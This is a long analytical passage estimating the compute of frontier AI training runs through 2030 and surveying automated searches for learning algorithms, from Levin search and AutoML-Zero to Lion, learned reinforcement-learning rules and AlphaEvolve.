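The figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is less certain. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, infers it from how much electricity developers had. Nesov assumes that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025 and used about 300 MW for its main run. That is enough power for 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 percent utilization. The number of chips, the utilization and the length of the run are all assumptions, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

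These runs were much smaller than a whole site could manage, partly because the sites were smaller when training began and partly because a large run takes chips away from everything else. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that each new GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, but OpenAI made it smaller. GPT-4.5, a very large model released a few months earlier, had disappointed many people, and You of Epoch AI thought OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

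A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 90 days takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents, even in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024, so the run would have occupied more than 40 percent of them. A year later OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and the same run would have needed 9 percent.

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. A 90-day training run using all the rest at the end of that year could have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But OpenAI's chips were spread over several sites, and its researchers needed many of them for experiments. SpaceXAI had the largest site but the least total compute of the five developers Epoch compared, about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

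### What limits a larger run

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030, assuming runs of two to nine months.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites, 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
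| Chip supply, 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Capacity of links between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected power to run short first. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, so the cluster for Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the operations per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

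New power stations cost little compared with the chips they would supply, but connecting them to the grid takes years. New transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a new power plant recently reached five years. SpaceXAI avoided the wait by bringing in gas turbines. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging it was running them without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May. The company responded to a request for an emergency shutdown by saying that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

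The supply of AI chips depends more on packaging and fast memory than on making the chips. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get at most a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the run would have required nearly all of them. Production is growing quickly, though. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

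A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and that a model makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters using 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This limit is very uncertain, because images, audio and video might triple the supply of data, but the quality of much of the text is doubtful. It also applies mainly to learning from existing material, since a model that practices on tasks and learns from the results can use compute without more web text. An algorithm that learned as much as people do from each example would loosen the limit further, but developers would have to find it first.

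Delays between chips matter because part of training has to happen in sequence. The chips must process a batch of tokens and update the parameters before they start the next batch. Adding chips allows larger batches, but beyond a *critical batch size* the extra tokens barely improve each update. A run therefore takes at least the number of updates multiplied by the time a signal takes to pass through the network and back. Epoch calls this the latency wall, and it allows a larger run than any of the other limits.

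### Linking distant sites

If no single site can get enough power, a developer could split the run across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. The sites would draw a total of 10 GW, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect them. At 30 percent utilization, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

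Each site holds a copy of the model and uses its share of every batch to compute corrections to it. The sites then combine their corrections and update all the copies. Epoch imagines training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That takes about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. If exchanging corrections is to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, each exchange has to take less than a quarter of a second.

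Light travels the length of the fiber in 24 milliseconds. Sending the corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes longer and would require links that carry 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. With those links, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

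The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch extrapolated from smaller experiments. DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the same run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds. Exchanging data between sites for 220 milliseconds per update would then make training take about 80 percent longer, unless the sites could calculate and communicate at the same time.

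Companies have limited experience with training runs spread across linked sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Linked sites also have more points of failure and need permits from many authorities. Epoch expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, and to link sites when they need more than about 10 GW.

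### The longest run worth starting

A developer could also get more compute by training for longer, but a run that starts early has to make do with older chips and algorithms. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have on a certain date. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L has effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier. Their product is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. Together these give a factor of 4.05 a year, so r is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's median estimate. Its 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

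In 8.6 months, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The calculation treats the chips and the algorithm as fixed once training begins. In practice, developers can add chips partway through. If they could also switch to better algorithms without starting again, longer runs would make sense.

If a successful search for algorithms made them improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would fall to 4.6 months, and the largest worthwhile run on a given set of chips would shrink by almost half. The developer would still gain overall, because each operation would achieve more.

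Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the 90 percent interval is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in compute would have to come from more or faster chips.

### Three paths to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

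Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that, given the physical constraints, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level if it kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch left open whether companies would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

A government might get there sooner. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, imagine the United States spending $244 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP, on one project for three years. NASA received the same share of GDP at the peak of the Apollo program. They estimate that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.

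Berg and Ho calculate from the budget that the project could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. They also projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project would take over most of the chips in the country, about 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, although the formula gives only 1.9 × 10²⁹ at the 40 percent utilization they use elsewhere. The chips would need 7.4 GW. Gas plants already planned for 2027 would supply more than that, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start such a project, could also cut off its supply of chips.

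Nesov's projection is for private companies and has a longer timeline. It assumes three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic for most of these models, at 40 percent utilization. It also assumes that a quarter to a third of a company's power goes to the main run in later years.

| Model year | Power for the run | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
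| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Nesov projects that training compute will grow almost fourfold a year until 2028 and then about 2.2-fold a year. His figure for 2030 is half of Epoch's, a small gap given how uncertain both are. Nesov is more pessimistic than Epoch about data. With 200 trillion distinct tokens available, the 2031 model would have about a fifteenth of the data it could use. It would have to train on the same data about four times and have four times as many parameters as would otherwise be ideal, so some of the extra compute would be less useful.

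### Construction and spending since

Training runs have so far kept up with Epoch's path. If compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the figure for 2026 is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Nesov's estimate of the actual figure. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026, it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

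Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is close to the latest estimate. Other sites have fallen short of forecasts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a delay from July to November for the last two buildings at Abilene, which did open in November. It also records a cut in the planned size of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million, after Epoch learned that some of the buildings were not for AI. In June, Epoch expected a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to set the record in late 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows that in October Epoch cut its projection for that site from 3.7 million to 2.25 million.

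OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A site that size could perform 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, a little more than Nesov expects for 2028, and 7.5 × 10²⁸ in 8.6 months. Epoch's 2030 run would still be almost three times larger, so the developer would have to keep expanding a single campus quickly or link several.

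The national project looks much harder to complete by the end of 2027. It would need more chips than the world had bought by the end of 2025. It would also need 7.4 GW, nearly half of the 15.7 GW of computing power at the 99 data centers Epoch tracks, some of which are outside the United States.

The budget of such a project would no longer be exceptional. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is three times the project's yearly budget, though not all of it is for AI. A government could still add to the largest project's compute by combining the companies' chips, which are now divided among competing projects. Berg and Ho estimate that combining existing resources would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five.

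Private spending may not keep rising at this pace. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. A sudden stop is still unlikely, because companies have already committed to this spending and many of the sites due by 2028 are under construction. A long slump would probably affect the runs of 2029 to 2031 more than earlier ones, because the later runs depend on power and buildings that companies have yet to order. Utilities already hesitate to sign very large contracts, partly because they worry that demand could fall or that a customer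 such as OpenAI could go bankrupt.

### Time that money cannot buy

Going straight from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be risky even for a developer with unlimited funds. Settings that work in a small run can fail in a large one, and some faults appear only when many more chips work together. Developers therefore do a series of trial runs, each larger than the last. Berg and Ho cite these trials as an obstacle to their own scenario, and suggest that the trials may be part of why GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than OpenAI expected.

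If the national project scaled up from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the same factor three times, with trials at 7 × 10²⁷ and 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP before the final run, the final run would take about 108 days on 27 million H100-equivalents. The trials would take only 4 and 20 days if they could use all the chips as efficiently as the final run.

But smaller runs can't use that many chips efficiently, because their critical batch size is smaller. If the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, and the critical batch size with the square root of the data, the number of updates grows only with the fourth root of compute. The smaller trial would use about 3 percent of the final run's compute but need 43 percent as many updates. If each update took as long as in the final run, the trials would take about 47 and 71 days. The true times would lie between these and the estimates that assume efficient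 use of the chips.

More chips would let the project run several trials of the same size at once, which helps when researchers already know what they want to compare. It wouldn't let them start the next size early, because they need the results of one trial to choose the settings for the next, and time to find out why a trial went wrong. The larger trials also need a large part of the final cluster, so they can't begin until that part is built. The project could skip them to meet a deadline, but a fault that appeared only at full scale might then waste months of computing on all 27 million chips.

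## Searching for learning algorithms by evolution and meta-learning

The largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is smaller than five of Cotra's six anchors, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference. A learning algorithm is a computer program, and the compute needed to find a better one depends mainly on how many wrong programs the search tests before it finds a good one.

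### Levin search

Levin search, a method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs every possible program in parallel. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the method with an example of two algorithms for the same problem. If someone doesn't know which is faster, running both in parallel, each at half speed, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

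There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal time. Each program p gets a share equal to its prior probability P(p), the estimated chance, before any testing, that p solves the problem. In the version in Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the search sets a time limit T, runs and tests each program for up to P(p) × T steps, and doubles T if none succeeds. If p solves the problem and takes t steps to run and check, it succeeds once T reaches t/P(p). Including the earlier rounds and the overshoot from doubling, the whole search takes at most about four times t/P(p).

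The usual prior halves with each extra bit of program length, so finding a solution that is l bits long takes about

t × 2ˡ

steps. The factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets, which is why theorists regard the method as close to optimal. But it can be enormous, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) blames it for the method's limited practical use.

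For example, suppose each line of a program is one of 64 possible instructions, which takes 6 bits to specify, and testing a program takes 2 × 10⁸ FLOP, as much as training microgpt. Leaving out the factor of four, the search takes:

| Lines in the solution | Programs of that length | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds on one H100 |
| 8 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 2.6 years on one H100 |
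| 12 | 5 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²⁹ | 26 years on Colossus 2 |
| 14 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10³³ | 106,000 years on Colossus 2 |

Fourteen lines is a realistic length. A small neural network and its training procedure take 14 lines in the programming language that Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) designed for *AutoML-Zero*, and each line has far more than 64 options. Schmidhuber quotes Levin as acknowledging that such factors, 2^500 for example, are finite only in a mathematical sense.

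Now suppose a better prior gives the right instruction a 1 in 4 chance at each line instead of 1 in 64. Finding the 14-line program then takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or just over a minute on one H100. The whole reduction in compute comes from the prior, since the computer and the problem are the same as before.

Marcus Hutter tried to remove the factor instead. His method in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also searches for mathematical proofs of how fast each program runs. According to Schmidhuber, this cuts the multiplying factor to less than 5 but adds a fixed amount of computation of unknown size, which may be just as prohibitive.

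Learning from earlier problems is a more practical way to save computation. Schmidhuber's system spends half its time on programs that begin with its most recent solution. It first learned to print any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and solved it for 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Reusing the first solution made the later search about 1,000 times faster.

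*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) updates the prior more directly. The system writes programs using a grammar in which every rule has a probability, and it raises the probabilities of rules that appear in past solutions. It also adds each solution to a library as a single instruction and gives half of the library's probability to the newest one. The search can then reuse a ten-line routine by choosing one likely instruction.

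Achille and Soatto (2025) proved in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that past data can speed up the search for a solution by up to a factor of 2^n, where n is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. Each shared bit can therefore halve the search. The better prior in the example above supplies 56 bits about the 14-line program. The theory assumes there is a way to check any proposed solution. Checking a learning algorithm requires a training run, which would be very large for an algorithm meant to produce AGI.

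### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues at Google wanted to know how far a search could get with almost no built-in knowledge of machine learning. Each candidate is a program with three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup runs once and can store starting values in memory. For each training example, Predict reads the input and writes its prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. After training, the system runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error.

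The team let the programs use 65 basic operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying two numbers or averaging a list. They left out derivatives, the usual tool for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, so the search had to find a substitute.

In the main experiment, each of 10,000 processor cores started with a population of 100 empty programs. Each core repeatedly picked ten programs at random and copied the best. It usually mutated the copy. It then added the copy to the population and deleted the oldest program. A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, change one of an instruction's inputs or settings, or rewrite one of the three parts at random. The cores occasionally exchanged programs.

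The team used simple tasks so that each test took little compute. Programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs, each compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Many mutations have no effect, for instance because they write to memory that the program never reads. The system therefore trained each new program on ten examples, tested it on ten more and turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matched one of up to 100,000 in storage, the system reused the earlier score. This made the search four times as fast, and stopping weak candidates early sped it up by about another factor of five.

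Each core processed 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. If all 10,000 cores kept that up for the full five days, they processed between 9 × 10¹² and 4 × 10¹³ candidates, including duplicates. Assuming 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per core, the search took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a few million per candidate. One H100 performs more than that total in a day.

The team also tried generating programs at random. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, with the search restricted to the necessary operations, only one random program in 10⁷ was good enough, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. On data from a small neural network, random search found no adequate program. Evolution found the network's prediction formula and, when it had to handle 100 different tasks, also found backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter should change. However, for that experiment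 the team allowed only operations used in such networks and fixed the length of each part of the program, so they supplied much of the prior themselves.

The main experiment gave the search fewer hints. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a standard two-layer neural network on new pairs of object types. The best program overall scored 84.1 percent on full-size images, compared with 82.2 percent for the neural network, which the team had tuned with the same total compute. The program used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, including averaging the parameters over the course of training and scaling every correction to the same size.

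Other runs started from a working neural network and adapted it to the task. When training had to be short, all 30 runs produced gradually shrinking step sizes, a technique people commonly use, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer, so the search was clearly doing more than finding one good program by luck.

More compute also helped. In a simplified version of the main experiment, the share of runs that produced a program better than the neural network was zero with 10 cores, 10 percent with 100 cores, and 53 percent with 1,000 cores.

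But everything the team identified in the best program was already known, and the program performed far worse than the image-recognition systems of the time. The language had no loops, so the search had to discover each layer of a network separately. The language also handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that compare examples within a batch. Some programs worked only at the size of the test tasks. One set its step size to the length of a list of numbers, which worked well for small images but badly for large ones. A person had to find the problem in the code and fix it.

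### Lion

Three years later, some of the same researchers limited the search to one part of training, the optimizer. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, instead of an empty program. Each candidate program receives the parameters, the gradient (each parameter's effect on the loss), a step size and two stored variables, which it can combine using 45 mathematical functions to compute a change to the parameters.

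The search space is still huge. AdamW takes nine lines in their notation. With ten variables to choose from and two inputs per line, there are about 10³³ nine-line programs, even ignoring numerical constants. The team tested two million random programs, and the best was still significantly worse than AdamW.

Testing one candidate took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. Each search ran for about three days on 100 chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but the system skipped about 90 percent of them as equivalent to earlier ones and trained only 20,000 to 30,000. The team ran five searches from AdamW and then another round from the best program found, using about 3,000 chip-days in total. At 35 percent of peak speed, the chips would have performed about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in four seconds. A full test took about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, billions of times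 as much as in AutoML-Zero, so the search could run far fewer tests.

The searches also overfitted to their proxy tasks. Candidates kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. This began 15 percent of the way through one run and 90 percent of the way through another. Across 50 runs, the searches that overfitted later tended to find optimizers that worked better on the larger task.

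The team therefore selected the final optimizer in stages. Promising programs first had to beat AdamW on a task ten times larger than the proxy, and those that did were then tested on a task 100 times larger than the proxy. This takes much less compute than testing every candidate at full size, but it misses optimizers that do badly on small tasks and well on large ones. The models the team wanted to train took more than 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy.

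The researchers then simplified the winning program by hand, removing functions that made no difference, and called the result Lion. It stores a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, and each step works as follows:

direction = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)

new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient

The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from a small pull toward zero. AdamW also stores a running average of the squared gradients and uses it to adjust the step for each parameter. Lion saves memory by not storing this second average.

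Lion's gains depended heavily on what the team trained. An image-recognition model trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW while using a third to a fifth of the compute, and an image generator needed 2.3 times fewer training steps. On small text datasets, Lion was up to twice as efficient. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, a relative of Adam. They did score slightly higher on average on other language tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that large, high-quality datasets reduce the differences between optimizers. The gain seems to have been smallest in the setting closest to the training of today's leading models.

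Google used Lion in its search advertising system, and MosaicML trained MPT-7B, an open language model, with it in 2023. But Lion has not replaced AdamW. The most prominent alternative to AdamW since then has been Muon, which people designed by hand. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its large language model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon in 2025.

### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

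In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its learning rule determines how each reward changes its future behavior. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses an outer loop to improve that rule over many training runs.

In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) kept a standard learning rule and searched for programs that give the agent extra rewards for exploring. One such program, which people had already invented, contains two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to imitate its output. Their outputs differ most in unfamiliar situations, so rewarding the difference leads the agent to places it hasn't seen.

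The search covered tens of thousands of programs, each with at most seven components. Testing all of them in the environments that needed the most compute would have taken decades on one GPU. The researchers first tested programs in environments that needed little compute and dropped the ones that did badly. They also predicted each program's performance from how often it used each component. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with actual scores, but that was enough to find most of the best programs after searching half the space. Two new programs matched or beat published human designs on tasks as different as navigating a grid and controlling a simulated walking robot.

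*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) went further by using the outer loop to learn the rule itself, in the form of a neural network. The agent outputs probabilities for its actions and some further predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The rule network takes these outputs and the rewards that followed as input and sets targets for what the agent should have produced. The agent then adjusts itself to come closer to those targets. The outer loop uses gradients to change the rule network so that agents following it earn more reward. The gradients give the direction in which to change the network, whereas a random mutation has to be tested to find out whether it helped.

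The team trained the rule on 57 Atari video games, using 1,024 TPU v3 processor cores for about 64 hours. Even if the cores ran at peak speed throughout, that is at most about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule outscored all existing human-designed rules on Atari and beat leading methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had not encountered during the search. A second rule, trained on 103 environments, did better on unfamiliar tasks than the first, which suggests that the variety of the training environments limits how general a rule can become.

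This is stronger evidence for automated search than Lion is, because the rule beat the best human designs and kept its advantage on new games. It doesn't show that the same approach would improve the training of large language models, where a single inner loop can take millions of times as much compute as training an agent on Atari.

### AI-generating algorithms

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed automating the whole process of building AGI. Most researchers try to build it by hand, inventing one component at a time in the hope that someone will eventually combine them. Clune thought this might take dozens or hundreds of components, many of which would interact in unpredictable ways. An AI-generating algorithm would instead discover the components automatically.

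An AI-generating algorithm would have three parts, which Clune called pillars. The first searches for network architectures, as neural architecture search does. The second learns the learning algorithms. The third generates the environments in which agents train, and Clune considered it the hardest and least studied.

Clune's main argument comes from the history of computer vision. Researchers spent years designing ways to detect edges and textures, until around 2012 networks that learned their own did better. Clune expected learned learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. Evolution is also one example of the approach working, since this simple process produced human intelligence.

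Generating environments is hard because nobody knows what to reward. A test of general intelligence would give no guidance at the start. Clune borrows the example of trying to breed intelligent bacteria by selecting those that score best on IQ tests, which would fail because they would all score zero. Rewarding small improvements can also lead to a dead end. For example, engineers trying to heat food faster would probably not have invented the microwave oven, which came from research on radar.

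### Other agents as a source of tasks

One solution is to let agents provide tasks for each other. If two populations compete, each improvement by one side makes the other side's task harder, so the difficulty rises with the agents' ability. Cooperation can have a similar effect, because agents have to adapt as their teammates learn.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward when they all stayed out of sight, and the seekers when they could see a hider. Neither team earned reward directly for using the objects.

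At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps, and within about 10 million more the hiders learned to move the ramps out of reach first. After about 380 million games, the seekers found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't known the simulator allowed. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could move.

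Such competition produces a series of tasks that no one has to design, but the environment limits what agents can learn. As Clune points out, no amount of playing Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. The hide-and-seek agents could only learn to use boxes, ramps and walls. Clune therefore wanted the environment to change as well.

POET, a system that Clune helped develop, does this with obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. It starts with one easy course and one agent. When the agent does well enough, POET copies the course and alters the copy slightly, for example by widening a gap or raising a tree stump. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current agents nor too easy for any of them, then assigns it a copy of the agent that does best on it. Agents can also move between courses, and an agent that had learned a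 better way of moving on one course often replaced an agent that was stuck on another.

POET can still only make courses from hills, gaps and stumps. Clune proposed using neural networks to generate environments of any kind, though this makes the search space much larger. In an early test, a network trained on images generated by another network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times as fast as it did with real images, even though a person would not recognize anything in the generated images.

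### Would this take as much compute as evolution?

If evolution is the only example of the approach working, it may also indicate how much compute the approach needs, which the evolution anchor estimates at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Clune agreed that evolution had used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that generating environments might take orders of magnitude more compute than anyone had in 2019.

Clune replied that researchers can copy the principles that made evolution work without simulating everything evolution did. For example, an algorithm could generate useful challenges directly, without a planet full of organisms. Clune also argued that the outer loop can be inefficient if the learner it produces is efficient, just as evolution was slow but produced people who learn quickly. Simple methods that can use more compute have also tended to outperform others as chips improved. Clune thought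 this path somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach AGI first, but was very uncertain and expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near term.

The largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2019, yet the leading systems still rely mainly on algorithms designed by people. This is only weak evidence against Clune's proposal, because few groups have tried to combine all three of its parts at that scale.

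Some of the savings Clune hoped for have already happened in narrower searches. Real and colleagues note that, within two years, comparable searches for network architectures went from needing hundreds of graphics chips to needing one, thanks to better choices of what to search. Shortcuts made AutoML-Zero's search about 20 times faster. But a project with 10²⁸ FLOP for its search would have to improve on evolution's efficiency by a factor of 10¹³.

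Achille and Soatto's result gives a rough estimate of how much information that would take. If each useful bit halves the search, shortening it by a factor of 10¹³ would take about 43 bits, or seven lines of the 64-instruction language above. That is surprisingly little, although evolution is not a Levin search and nobody knows which 43 bits would help.

The searches so far got most of their useful information from people. The search that found Lion started from AdamW, and Alet and colleagues built their programs from components that researchers had already found useful. Clune also suggested using human knowledge, by having the environment generator take tasks from textbooks and videos on the internet. Language models can use this knowledge more directly. They have learned from large amounts of human code, so they can propose plausible changes to a program, whereas AutoML-Zero made random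 ones.

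## Searching for algorithms with language-model agents

AutoML-Zero processed roughly 10¹³ programs and rediscovered known techniques. A search that uses a language model to write the candidates can start from those techniques because the model supplies, in Levin's terms, a better prior.

Better candidates let a search use its compute on fewer, larger tests. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) used language models to design a component of other language models. It generated 1,350 candidates, about ten billion times fewer than AutoML-Zero. Its smallest tests each took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with a few million for AutoML-Zero's, if we count six operations per parameter per token. If all 1,350 candidates got such a test, the total was about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, four times AutoML-Zero's total.

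Xu and colleagues also traced where the designs came from. Before the search began, they gave the system about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. The system drew 51.7 percent of its designs from these notes and 38.2 percent from its own earlier experiments. The other 10.1 percent were new. Among the 105 most successful designs, only 6.6 percent were new and 44.8 percent came from earlier experiments. So about 4 percent of the new ideas succeeded, compared with about 7 percent of those from experiments. The prior evidently works well for variations on known methods. It would probably help much less in finding a kind of algorithm nobody has described, which is what Byrnes thinks AGI needs.

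### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this type is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, developed at Google DeepMind. The user describes a problem in words and supplies a simple program that solves it badly. The user also has to supply the evaluator, as Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains. The evaluator is a program that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

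1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier programs, usually one with a high score.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the parent, some other programs from the archive and any notes from earlier tests.
3. A language model proposes a change to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. It can also return a note about what went wrong, which Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends keeping specific and concise.
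5. The new program, its score and any note go into the archive.

A search that always chose the best program as the parent could get stuck on one approach. AlphaEvolve combines two ways of avoiding this, according to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026). The first, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each of several types. The second divides the programs into "islands", populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. AlphaEvolve also uses two models, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one for deeper suggestions.

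The loop can find results that its models did not learn in training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it 20 percent of the time. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that case since 1969. It did this by rewriting a search procedure in 15 successive mutations, which changed the optimizer and the loss function, among other things.

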